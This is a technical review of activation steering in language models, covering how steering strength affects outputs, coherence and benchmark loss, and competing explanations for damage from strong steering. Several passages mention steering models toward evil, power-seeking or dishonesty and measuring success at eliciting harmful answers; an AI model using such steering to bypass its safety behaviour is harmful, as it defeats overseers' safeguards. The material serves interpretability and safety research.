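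The total probability of the target concept never falls as steering strength increases. It follows an S-shaped curve, but not exactly the logistic curve that linear log-odds would give. The slope of the concept's log-odds is the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it, and both averages rise as steering gets stronger. Grouping tokens can therefore make the log-odds slightly nonlinear even when every logit is linear in steering strength.

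The final result concerns the training loss, also called cross-entropy. For small α it rises by

½ α² × (variance of M)

where the variance is over the tokens likely to come next, averaged over contexts. There is no term in α itself because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss. The variance also indicates which vectors do the most damage. A vector that raises the logits of all the likely tokens equally changes nothing, while one that drives them apart is costly.

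The quadratic formula holds only near a = 0. In the three-token example, it gives a rise of 0.079a². The table compares this with the actual rise, assuming the correct next token is drawn from the unsteered probabilities.

| Strength | Quadratic prediction | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.116 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 5.16 |

Here the formula underestimates the damage, whereas the similar formula Watts and colleagues tested on fine-tuning usually overestimated it. As the strength grows further, the actual rise in the simplified model approaches a straight line with a slope of about 1.85. In a real transformer it levels off, because of a component the simplified model leaves out.

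### Why very strong steering erases the prompt

In a standard transformer, every attention block and MLP reads the residual stream through a normalisation layer, so however long the steered activation is, the later layers receive an input of ordinary size and can add only a limited amount to the stream. Just before the final normalisation, the stream is therefore

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) contains everything the later layers have added and stays within a fixed bound. As α grows, αv becomes far larger than the other two terms. The final normalisation then removes its length and keeps only its direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits approach those of the normalised steering vector on its own, or of −v for strong negative steering. The prompt no longer has any influence on the output.

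Suppose v is at right angles to h and the added vector is η times as long as h. After the sum is rescaled to length 1, its component along v is η/√(1 + η²) and its component along h is 1/√(1 + η²).

| η | Component along v | Component along h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.10 |

Increasing η from 0.1 to 1 makes the component along v about seven times larger. Increasing it from 1 to 10 makes that component only 1.4 times larger and mainly shrinks what remains of the original activation.

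This curvature lies inside the network, unlike that of the softmax, so it bends the log-odds as well as the probabilities. At extreme strengths, the tokens with the highest M take all the probability in the simplified model, but in a transformer the logits settle at finite values, so several tokens can remain likely. At strength 200, the most likely next tokens under a joy vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". If steering continues at every new position, the model ends up drawing every word from the same distribution, which produces a jumble of joyful words rather than an answer.

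### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, using steering vectors for twelve traits and topics. They plotted how the probabilities of individual tokens changed with steering strength, choosing the eight tokens that were most likely at strength 200. Most had a single peak and a few kept rising, as the theory predicts. Choosing tokens this way leaves out any that peaked early and then vanished, so the plots are a weaker test of the claim that unrelated tokens peak first.

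Steering early layers gave less tidy results, and the tokens that became more likely were often unrelated to the concept. The theory also predicts that the tokens with the highest M dominate at large strengths. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found this when they steered the last layer, but it did not generally hold at intermediate layers, presumably because later layers transform the vector before it reaches the logits.

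The predicted S-shaped curve for whole concepts had more exceptions, though Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the prediction as more often true than false. At each steering strength, the models wrote 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present. The curves were erratic for Llama 2, for early layers, and for harder concepts such as lying. Over some ranges of strength, the most likely token was a punctuation mark, and the text degenerated into rows of dashes or full stops.

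One deviation came from the judge's scoring. As Gemma 3 1B was steered more strongly towards evil, the judge's score for the concept rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came largely from the judge counting words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter instruction removed most of it. The original instruction also accepted any related word, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a score near 100% at high strength does not mean the model was writing usable text about the concept.

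The predictions about cross-entropy held up best. On a million tokens of web text, the loss was lowest around zero strength, rose in both directions, and levelled off when steering was very strong. Accuracy on MMLU also fell as the evil vector grew stronger.

### Preference and competence on the same scale

A judge that counts concept words cannot tell a stronger preference from a loss of competence. Xu and colleagues measure the two separately, using pairs of answers to the same question. One answer, A₊, shows the target concept and the other, A₋, shows its opposite. For a request to review a restaurant, these might be a favourable and an unfavourable review. If the model gives them probabilities P₊ and P₋, the two measures are

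preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Utility is meant to measure whether the model still does the task, whichever answer it favours. If steering changes the probabilities of the two answers from 0.03 and 0.01 to 0.0009 and 0.0001, preference doubles from 1.1 to 2.2. A test that compared only the two answers would count this as a success, even though together they have become 40 times less likely and utility has fallen from −3.2 to −6.9.

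Xu and colleagues applied these measures to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They tested power-seeking answers, agreement with psychopathic statements, and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. They compared steering vectors with LoRA, which restricts the weight change to a product of two thin matrices, and with direct fine-tuning of one matrix in an MLP. In each case they multiplied the finished change by a factor m and varied m.

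All three kinds of intervention produced similar curves. Preference typically passed through three regions:

- **Linear:** when m is small, preference changes roughly in proportion to it.
- **Transitional:** as m grows, the slope changes noticeably.
- **Flat:** beyond that, further increases in m have little effect.

Utility was highest near m = 0, stayed close to its maximum over a narrow range, then declined in both directions and levelled off.

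When each answer is a single token, the softmax denominators cancel and preference is the difference between two logits, so any bend in the curve must come from the network. With longer answers, the denominators don't cancel completely, because the model is predicting from two different texts after the first token where the answers differ. The softmax could therefore cause part of the bend in those curves.

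Normalisation alone can explain why the curves for steering vectors flatten, since it makes the logits approach fixed values. The same reasoning suggests that the effect of a weight change to one layer should also level off, though possibly at different values for different prompts. Scaling the change by m adds mΔWh to the layer's output, and the direction of ΔWh can depend on the input h however large m becomes. Xu and colleagues attribute the loss of utility to activations leaving the region that ordinary inputs reach, which is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

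Utility is also narrower than everyday competence. If steering makes a model write a different but equally good favourable review, the model gives less probability to the particular review in the test, and its utility falls. Small declines in utility near zero steering strength may therefore partly reflect a change of wording.

### When the text falls apart

Scoring the text directly shows how severe the decline can be. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B by adding the average difference between its activations and those of a fine-tuned copy on the same prompts. They did this at each of the first 16 of the model's 64 layers. Another model then scored the coherence of 313 responses from 0 to 100, and scores above 50 counted as coherent.

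| Strength | Coherent responses | Average coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 | 94.1 |
| 3 | 63 of 313 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 | 4.3 |

At strength 3, one response began by repeating a formatting marker, and at strength 5 the response to the same prompt was almost empty. Cao and colleagues tested only five strengths, and they caution that their results do not establish a sudden transition at any particular point.

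The number of coherent responses can fall steeply without an equally abrupt change inside the network. If every token has a 0.1% chance of making the rest of the text incoherent, about 74% of 300-token responses will stay coherent. If that chance rises to 1%, only about 5% will.

Steering can also reduce a model's ability while its text stays fluent. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. They chose settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence of a well-behaved, unsteered model. Even at those settings, fixed-strength steering lowered the model's results on MMLU and on two tests of open-ended answers, and at higher strengths the results collapsed.

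The method was also sensitive to the choice of layer. Compassion steering worked best at layer 29 of 80, but strong steering beyond layer 30 severely reduced coherence. With compassion steering, the model became less coherent over the course of ten-turn conversations and repeated itself more than it did without steering.

Part of this damage comes from moving activations unnecessarily. One of Herbster and colleagues' alternatives changes a token's activation only if it lies on the wrong side of a boundary between the two kinds of text, and moves it only as far as a set target. This preserved the model's abilities better in most cases. The exception was honesty steering in Llama, where activations from neutral prompts lay near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, so the method moved them too.

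The usable steering strength depends on how much benchmark loss is acceptable. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested contrastive activation addition on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, steering each behaviour up and down. For each of the 56 combinations, Raj looked for the most effective strength that kept the loss on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a set limit, then tested that strength on new questions.

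With a budget of one percentage point, 32 of the 56 cases had no usable strength above zero. Of the 24 strengths that qualified, only 9 stayed within the budget on the new questions. With a budget of three points, 55 strengths qualified and 44 of them stayed within it. Raj counted statistical uncertainty as possible damage, so some failures at the strictest budget may be due to too few test questions rather than real losses.

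Other abilities still declined at the strengths chosen for the three-point budget. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6%, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10.2 points. With only 64 problems, the drop in accuracy was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Language-modelling loss rose more with larger pushes, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

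Raj also found a case where steering in one direction had the opposite of its intended effect. In free-form answers, steering towards hallucination raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a four-point scale, but steering away from it raised the score by the same amount. A first-order approximation predicts that opposite pushes have opposite effects. Here the equal increases show no net linear effect, only a response that does not depend on the sign of the push. The same vectors had worked in both directions when the models chose between two given answers, so the failure may come from having the models write an answer instead of choosing one.

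### Measuring strength against the activation

In a control experiment, Cao and colleagues steered the same Qwen model at strength 3 with a vector from a different fine-tuned copy, at layers 22 to 25 instead of 0 to 15. All 313 responses stayed coherent, compared with 63 in the main test at the same nominal strength. The strength α means little on its own, because the size of the push also depends on the length of the steering vector and the number of layers steered, and the effect of the push depends on the length of the activations.

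Raj therefore measures strength as the length of the added vector divided by the average length r of the unsteered activations at that layer:

η = |α| ‖v‖ / r

As in the normalisation example above, η is the steering vector's length divided by the activation's length. Later layers rescale the residual stream before using it, so η determines how far steering can turn their input. A steering vector of length 20 is 40% as long as an activation of length 50, but only 10% as long as one of length 200.

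Differences of this size occur within a single model. In all the models that *Angular Steering* (2025) tested, activation length grew exponentially with depth, and the pattern differed even between models of the same family. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that activations also get longer as models get larger. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that large fixed strengths lowered Gemma 2 2B's MMLU scores most at early layers, as one would expect if activations are shortest there.

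Steering strengths can differ even more between models. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used strengths of 8 to 14 for a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 for a Gemma model. Longer activations in Gemma are a likelier explanation than the study's main one, which is the length of the directions taken from each model. The study's formula divides out that length before adding the vector.

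Within a layer, the average activation length is usually a reasonable unit for steering strength. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured activations at the last token of several thousand question-and-answer texts. Beyond the first three layers, the standard deviation of their lengths was at most 15% of the average in all eight models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead scales each push by the individual activation's length, and tests strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

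A relative strength of 1 is very large by the standards of ordinary text. In the vision-language model that *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered, the activations had average lengths of 244 to 391, while the differences between emotional and neutral inputs had lengths of 33 to 59. A push as long as the activation would have been about seven times as long as these differences. *FearCaut-Qwen* therefore rejected the activation's length as its unit of strength. Herbster and colleagues likewise measure strength relative to the gap between the two kinds of text, which ties it to a difference that the model produces.

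Scaling pushes by the length of the activations makes them comparable, but their effects can still differ. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that coherence collapsed under steering at layer 24 of a 2-billion-parameter model, where the activations had a length of about 188, compared with 75 at layer 22. The paper attributes the collapse to a push 2.5 times larger. But the push was larger because the method multiplied its strength by the length of the activations, so it was apparently no larger relative to them.

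Raj's measurements show the same limitation. Raj steered one behaviour at several depths, keeping the relative steering strength η at 0.20, and measured the change in each of the others. The average change in the probability of the other behaviours was 0.036 when steering was applied around 42% of the way through the network, but only 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths tested.

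## Whether strong steering fails because activations leave their usual region

Papers on steering often explain this damage by where the steered activations end up. The explanation has four premises:

1. Ordinary inputs produce activations in only a small part of activation space, the usual activation region. Many papers call it the activation manifold.
2. A strong push in a straight line takes an activation out of that region.
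3. The later layers handle activations outside the region badly, because training never adjusted them for such activations.
4. This bad handling causes most of the loss of competence.

The second premise almost follows from the first, since a straight line eventually leaves any bounded region, but how soon it leaves depends on the region's shape. Suppose the region is a circle of radius 10 and the push starts on the circle and runs along its tangent. After a push of length s, the activation's distance from the circle is √(100 + s²) − 10, which is 0.05 for a push of 1, 1.2 for a push of 5 and 4.1 for a push of 10. For short pushes, this distance grows with the square of the push, as the error of a first-order approximation does. A push at right angles to the circle leaves it immediately.

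The third premise is plausible but not guaranteed, because later layers might handle some unfamiliar activations well. The fourth is the hardest to establish, because a stronger push also increases the activation's norm, changes which tokens the attention heads attend to, and displaces information from the prompt. Any of these could cause the failure.

### What a good curve fit can show

Xu and colleagues turned the explanation into a formula. They assume that activations from inputs the model handles well lie on or near a low-dimensional region, and that the later layers' ability to decode an activation never improves as it moves further away. The average of this ability at steering strength m is the validity, D(m), which they model as

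D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the region, L determines how quickly validity falls on either side of that point, and p how steeply it falls far away. Positive and negative strengths have separate values of all three. The two log-odds from the previous section then follow

preference = (αm + β) D(m) + b

utility = β′ D(m) + b′

For small m, validity is close to 1 and preference is nearly linear in m. Falling validity moves both preference and utility towards constants. Utility has no term in m because Xu and colleagues assume that the steering vector is at right angles to whatever direction controls competence.

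The formulas fit the measured curves closely, with R² above 0.95 in most settings. But they are flexible, with nine adjustable parameters for each preference curve and eight for each utility curve. Xu and colleagues estimated m₀ and L from the response curves themselves and did not measure how far any activation was from the region.

Normalisation alone can produce the same curves. Imagine a network whose later layers only rescale the steered activation h + mv to length 1 and read off its component along some direction w. If v is at right angles to h and r is the length of h, the output is

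(w·h + m w·v) / r × (1 + m²‖v‖² / r²)^(−1/2)

This is exactthe preference formula, with m₀ = 0, L = r²/‖v‖² and p = ½. If w is at right angles to v, it becomes the utility formula. If v is not at right angles to h, the match is still exact, but with different constants. The imaginary network has no usual region and treats every direction alike, yet the validity-decay model would fit it perfectly. A good fit is therefore evidence for the shape of the curves, which several mechanisms predict, but not for the claim about regions.

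### Two routes between the same endpoints

A better test compares a path inside the region with one that leaves it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026). They averaged the activations at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer. The seven averages form a ring in the order of the week, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through them. They did the same for months, letters and ages.

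They then replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points between two averages, either along the curve or along a straight line. Probability passed steadily from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. In some cases, unrelated tokens together became more likely than any single answer near the midpoint of the line.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured how unusual the outputs were by fitting a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and adding up the outputs' distance from it along each path. They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow this second curve. In the last two columns, a score of 1 means a path lies exactly on the activation curve.

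| Task | Output distance, curved path | Output distance, straight path | Match to activation curve, recovered path | Match to activation curve, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The reverse test matters because its search started from the outputs and still found paths that bend roughly as the activations do. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for a model's estimate of a distribution's mean. Steering in a straight line from one average activation to another gave outputs far from any distribution with the right spread, while following the curve kept the outputs closer to one.

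These results are good evidence for the first three premises in tasks with an obvious order, but weaker evidence for the fourth. An output split between Monday and Thursday is unusual but not incoherent. The straight paths also ran between two ordinary activations, whereas strong steering usually goes well beyond such activations.

### Length, attention and direction

Adding a steering vector usually makes the activation longer, and some researchers blame this growth for the damage that strong steering causes. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this explanation on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They steered truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity at a layer three quarters of the way through each model. In one comparison, they added a fixed vector to the activation and then either left the result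 alone or shrank it to the activation's original length. The two versions behaved very similarly at all steering strengths.

In another comparison, they turned every activation until its component along the steering vector was a set fraction γ of its length. They either rotated the activation at constant length or added enough of the vector to reach γ. The two methods give activations that point in the same direction and differ only in length. At high γ, rotation raised perplexity much more than addition did and lowered MMLU scores further. Making the rotated activations 1.2 times longer at γ = 0.7 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the effect on the target by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

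It's unclear why length mattered in the second comparison but not in the first, since both compared activations with the same direction but different lengths. Extra length didn't cause the harm in either case. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information besides the target concept. Whatever the reason, the next layer normalises its input, so it adds the same update at either length, and that update changes the direction of a longer activation less.

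*Selective Steering* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It found that a rotation that preserves the activations' length changed behaviour far more effectively than a formula that does not, and it attributes a collapse of coherence, especially in small models, to the changes in length. The study judged steering mainly by whether models complied with harmful requests, so its results may not directly conflict with the perplexity measurements.

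Saturation is a stronger alternative explanation. At very high steering strengths, normalisation erases the prompt's influence, as the previous section described. That would damage competence even if the later layers could decode the result perfectly.

*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) attributes part of the damage from steering to attention heads being diverted from the tokens they normally attend to. Its method removes the part of the steering vector that diverts them. In a test with power-seeking, that part made up only a small fraction of the vector's length, and steering kept over 95% of its effect without it. If such a small part causes much of the damage, the total distance from ordinary activations is a poor predictor of that damage.

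A badly chosen direction can also make steering fail. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, computed the Hessian of a behavioural loss with respect to the steering vector and called the directions of high curvature sharp. In all 36 conditions, across three 7- to 8-billion-parameter models, steering along sharp directions reversed the intended behaviour in 53% to 100% of cases. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the individual activation differences used to compute a vector point in the same direction.

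The steering vector's direction explains why steering can fail to have the intended effect or have the opposite one, but it doesn't explain all the damage at high strength. As strength increases, normalisation shrinks the prompt's contribution to the activation towards zero, whichever vector is added.

### Plateaus around ordinary activations

In experiments on early layers, pushing activations slightly out of their usual region changes almost nothing. If competence declined steadily with distance from that region, even these small pushes would do some harm.

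In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two prompts that differ only in their last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They moved the last token's activation after the first layer in a straight line from one prompt's value to the other's, and measured how far the final activation moved. The final activation hardly changed at first, jumped partway, and then hardly changed again. They call the flat parts stable regions; other papers call them activation plateaus.

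For prompts with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the response was nearly linear. Janiak and colleagues infer that such pairs lie in the same stable region. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and randomly initialised models had almost none. Models from several families behaved this way, but Gemma did not. When Janiak and colleagues moved the activation after layer 7 instead, the jump was gentler but still clear.

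A slope measured where the response is nearly flat badly underestimates the effect of a large intervention, as it did for the attention head that began with almost all its attention on one token. If the response saturates as the intervention grows, the slope overestimates the effect.

Plateaus seem to conflict with the nearly straight log-odds that Bigelow and colleagues measured. Part of the difference probably comes from which layer is steered, since plateaus weaken when fewer layers follow it. Averaging over prompts could account for some of the rest. If each prompt has one abrupt jump, and the jumps are spread evenly between steering strengths 1 and 3, the average rises in a straight line over that range.

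Plateaus may exist to remove noise. Under the theory of superposition, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles. Each active feature therefore produces faint false signals along the others, which the network must suppress while still responding to real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this theory's prediction that networks should respond more readily to a push along one feature than to a push of the same size spread over two.

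They rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B without changing their length and recorded the angle at which the response at the second-to-last layer crossed a threshold. They did this for pairs of directions and for mixtures of each pair. If x and y are the two parts of a push, each measured in units of the push that crosses the threshold alone, the boundary follows

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

When p = 2, whether a push crosses the threshold depends only on its total size. When p is above 2, a push that mixes the two directions has to be larger to cross it than a push along either direction alone.

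| Directions | Average p |
|---|---|
| Differences between texts with and without a concept | 2.42 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into parts | 2.28 |
| Directions chosen to have the largest effect on later layers | 2.21 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 |
| Directions of greatest variation | 2.03 |
| Random directions | 2.03 |

The result for concept directions held in five other models, but the effect is small. An even mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a single push, or 6% larger at p = 2.42. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the tested directions were somewhat misaligned with the true ones. The values of p in language models may therefore be low because researchers know the features only approximately.

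Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also point out that plateaus could come from a mechanism that returns activations to the usual region, and separate features would play no role. If so, the region is real, but later layers correct small departures from it instead of decoding them badly.

### From one basin to another

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) looked for this repair directly in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They drew a circle through an activation, centred on the origin so that every point had the same length, and passed the points through several layers. In some areas, which they call basins, neighbouring points ended up close together because the layers shrink small differences. In other areas, the layers amplify differences and the points spread apart, which creates barriers between basins.

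Ordinary activations from different texts lay in separate basins, whereas synthetic activations with the same average and correlations between coordinates generally shared one basin, with no barrier between them. A classifier using only barrier height distinguished ordinary pairs from synthetic ones with a score of 0.938 to 0.996 across the models tested (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Ordinary activations therefore occupy a more specific part of the space than we would predict from their average and correlations, which supports the first premise.

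The third premise needs more qualification. Many layers shortened the synthetic activations, whereas ordinary activations usually grow from layer to layer. After passing through more layers, the synthetic activations began to grow at nearly the ordinary rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the network moving them back towards the region ordinary activations occupy.

If that is right, steering works by moving an activation over a barrier into another basin, and it can fail by moving the activation too little or too far. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from helpful answers lay in different basins. Pushing only the first token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse to answer "Why is the sky blue?", and the activations of later tokens then mostly fell in that basin without further steering.

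In the main language test, Finlayson and colleagues averaged Llama 3.1's layer 16 activations over English and Chinese Wikipedia pages and used the difference between the averages as a steering vector. English, Chinese and Greek activations each had their own basin, and the English basin covered the largest area. If overshooting and undershooting cause failures, choosing a separate strength for each token, so that its activation lands at the lowest point of the next basin, should work better than using one strength for all tokens. The table gives the percentage of English tokens after which the steered model's most likely next token was Chinese, and the percentage after which it belonged to another language. In the remaining cases, it was punctuation or another neutral token.

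| How the strength was chosen | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full difference between averages | 59.2 | 58.6 | 17.2 | 18.7 |
| Best single strength | 68.1 | 74.8 | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| Lowest point of the next basin | 69.1 | 77.9 | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| Best strength for each token, chosen by its result | 79.1 | 82.4 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

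The basin method beat the best single strength on every measure, and its advantage was larger on web text, which was not used to tune that strength. But choosing the best strength for each token would have raised the share of Chinese by 11 points on Wikipedia, and the basin method raised it by only one. On web text, it gained about 3 points of a possible 7.6. The lowest point of a basin is evidently a useful target but often not the best one. The test also checked only the language of the next token, so it can't show whether basins explain the loss of coherence under strong steering.

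### Steering along curves and by rotation

If leaving the usual region causes the damage, methods that stay closer to it should do less harm. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) fits a curved coordinate system to a model's activations using polynomials of degree 2 or 3. It moves each activation in a straight line in those coordinates, which is a curve in the original space, and then restores the part of the activation that the coordinates don't capture.

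In Llama-3.2-1B, curved steering raised the probability of power-seeking answers by up to 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. Across two models and four behaviours tested with multiple-choice questions, curved steering did better in seven of eight cases. With open-ended answers, it did better in three cases, worse in four and equally well in one. For example, straight steering towards rudeness raised Llama's score by 85.7 points, while curved steering raised it by 26.1.

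The comparison measured how far the target behaviour moved but not how competence changed, so it doesn't test the fourth premise. The successes also may not depend on keeping activations in their usual region. Raval and colleagues found that activations in different clusters need different steering directions, and their method fits the direction and size of the push to each activation. Using one straight push per cluster might achieve much of the same gain.

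Curved methods also depend on how well researchers can estimate the region. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curves after reducing activations to 64 dimensions, but *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) found that every version of its own method trained on 64 dimensions had no effect. The paper leaves open whether the cause was the smaller space or too little training.

Rotation rests on a weaker assumption, that direction matters and length should stay fixed. *Angular Steering* rotates activations within a single plane and leaves the rest of the space alone. Adding a vector and removing a direction are both special cases of this method. There is good support for the assumption that direction matters. Aparin and Gaintseva found that linear probes could detect concepts almost equally well after they removed differences in length, while length alone was nearly useless for detecting them.

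Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, choose among all the rotations that reach a given alignment with the target. For an activation h and its replacement x, both of length 1, their method COAST minimises

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. This estimates how much the change disturbs other features, counting those that are often or strongly active more heavily. If Σ treats all directions alike, the answer is a plain rotation straight towards the target.

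In Qwen2.5-14B, this damage measure correlated with accuracy at below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. But Nguyen and colleagues produced the data by varying steering strength, and almost any measure that grows with strength would also correlate with the loss of accuracy. Comparing COAST with plain rotation is more informative. In all four models, COAST's average accuracy was within 0.35 points of plain rotation's, and its rate of success in eliciting harmful answers was within 2.1 points. COAST was up to 20% more accurate than adding a vector at the same success rate. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rotating each activation to a set alignment, and little from choosing the least disruptive rotation.

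COAST's damage measure also makes nearly the opposite prediction from the usual-region explanation. Suppose ordinary activations centre on zero and typically vary by 10 in one direction and by 1 in another. A push of 3 stays well inside the usual range in the first direction but goes far outside it in the second. If leaving the usual region causes the damage, the second push should be worse. Under COAST's measure, the first push has a damage score 100 times as high, because the model uses that direction heavily. Replacing Σ with its inverse would instead penalise pushes in directions where activations vary little, so running both versions at the same alignment would directly test the two predictions.

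### When a straight line is good enough

Defenders of ordinary steering can reply that a curved region is nearly flat over a short distance. In the circle example, a push of 1 ends only 0.05 from the circle, so a more elaborate method has almost nothing to correct. *PersonaManifold* (2026) found that the straight path between two personas nearly coincides with the path that follows the data for some pairs, but crosses areas with no observed personas for others.

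Raval and colleagues saw the same dependence in artificial data, where they could set the curvature. The two methods performed similarly at curvatures below 2, but straight steering failed above about 8, and the gap widened with steering strength. The similar slopes that Skifstad and colleagues measured across prompts also suggest that many ordinary activations don't need separate treatment. Researchers can choose between the methods by comparing the distance between two activations along the region with the straight-line distance. Raval and colleagues found ratios well above 1 for many pairs, though they estimated them with autoencoders whose distances grow where the training data are sparse.

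None of this explains why a straight push causes damage when it does fail. An experiment could settle this by varying distance from the usual region while holding fixed the other things that change with steering strength. Researchers could replace a prompt's activation with alternatives matched in length, angle from the original and effect on the target's logit. Some would be real activations from other prompts, and others would be synthetic ones far from any ordinary activation.

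If the damage comes from activations leaving their usual region, the real replacements should produce fluent text, perhaps on the wrong subject, while the synthetic ones should produce broken text. If the damage comes from erasing the prompt, the model should answer questions about the prompt equally badly with either kind of replacement. Variants of the experiment could test the other explanations.

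| Suspected cause | What to change | Expected result if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | Length, with direction fixed | Longer activations do more damage |
| Diverted attention | Restore the unsteered attention weights | Competence returns although the activation is still unusual |
| Poor direction | Direction, with angle and distance from the region fixed | Some directions do much more damage than others |

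Aparin and Gaintseva's comparisons come close to the first of these tests, and their results count against length as the cause. Wurgaft and colleagues matched the endpoints of their two paths but not the angles and lengths in between. They also measured how unusual the outputs were, not how much competence the model lost.

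## One steering vector on many prompts, and several vectors at once

A steering vector of reasonable strength can still fail because it points the wrong way for a particular prompt. To first order, adding αv changes an output on prompt i by αgᵢ·v, where gᵢ is the output's gradient on that prompt. Gradients differ between prompts, so the same vector can help on one and hurt on another, even if the output on each changes in proportion to α.

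Changing the strength doesn't fix this. If the effects on different prompts follow a bell curve whose average is 0.43 standard deviations above zero, a third of the prompts move the wrong way. Doubling the strength doubles both the average and the spread, so the same third still move the wrong way, and they move twice as far.

### Averaging differences that disagree

Each pair of opposed answers gives one activation difference dᵢ, and the steering vector v is the average of these differences. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between v and the individual dᵢ. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. If every difference has length 1, directional agreement equals the length of v, because the average of dᵢ·v is ‖v‖²:

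average of dᵢ·v / ‖v‖ = ‖v‖² / ‖v‖ = ‖v‖

The average squared error from using v in place of each dᵢ is then

average of ‖dᵢ − v‖² = 1 − ‖v‖²

When directional agreement is 0.9, v misses 19% of the squared length of a typical difference. At 0.5 it misses 75%, and at 0.25 it misses 94%.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested how well directional agreement predicts steering success. The experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about traits such as a preference for immediate rewards. For each trait, the researchers built a vector from 250 pairs of answers, added it at layer 13, and measured the change in the logit difference between the two answers on 500 new questions. The average effect across traits was positive, but the logit difference moved the wrong way on about a third of the questions.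 This share ranged from 3% to 50% across traits. Traits with higher directional agreement had larger effects and fewer reversals.

Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable traits and more than four times as long for the least steerable. By the formula above, these ratios correspond to agreement of about 0.5 and below 0.25, respectively. The differences within each dataset had similar lengths, so one steering strength would suit most questions if the direction were right.

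Some disagreement between the differences is harmless. The answer that shows the trait is sometimes A and sometimes B, so each difference contains a part for the letter as well as a part for the trait. Suppose the trait part has length 1 and the letter part, at right angles to it, has length √3. Each difference then has length 2 and a cosine of only 0.5 with the trait direction. In a balanced dataset, the letter parts cancel in the average, which then points exactly in the trait direction.

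High agreement doesn't guarantee a good vector either. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, some with instructions or examples that encouraged or discouraged the trait. The thesis reports that these additions raised directional agreement. With instructions and no answer in the prompt, ten pairs usually gave nearly the same vector as the full data. But no kind of prompt produced vectors that steered clearly better than the rest. A shared instruction probably makes the differences more alike without bringing them closer to the direction that controls the behaviour. Directional agreement is therefore more useful for predicting which traits will respond to steering than for choosing training prompts.

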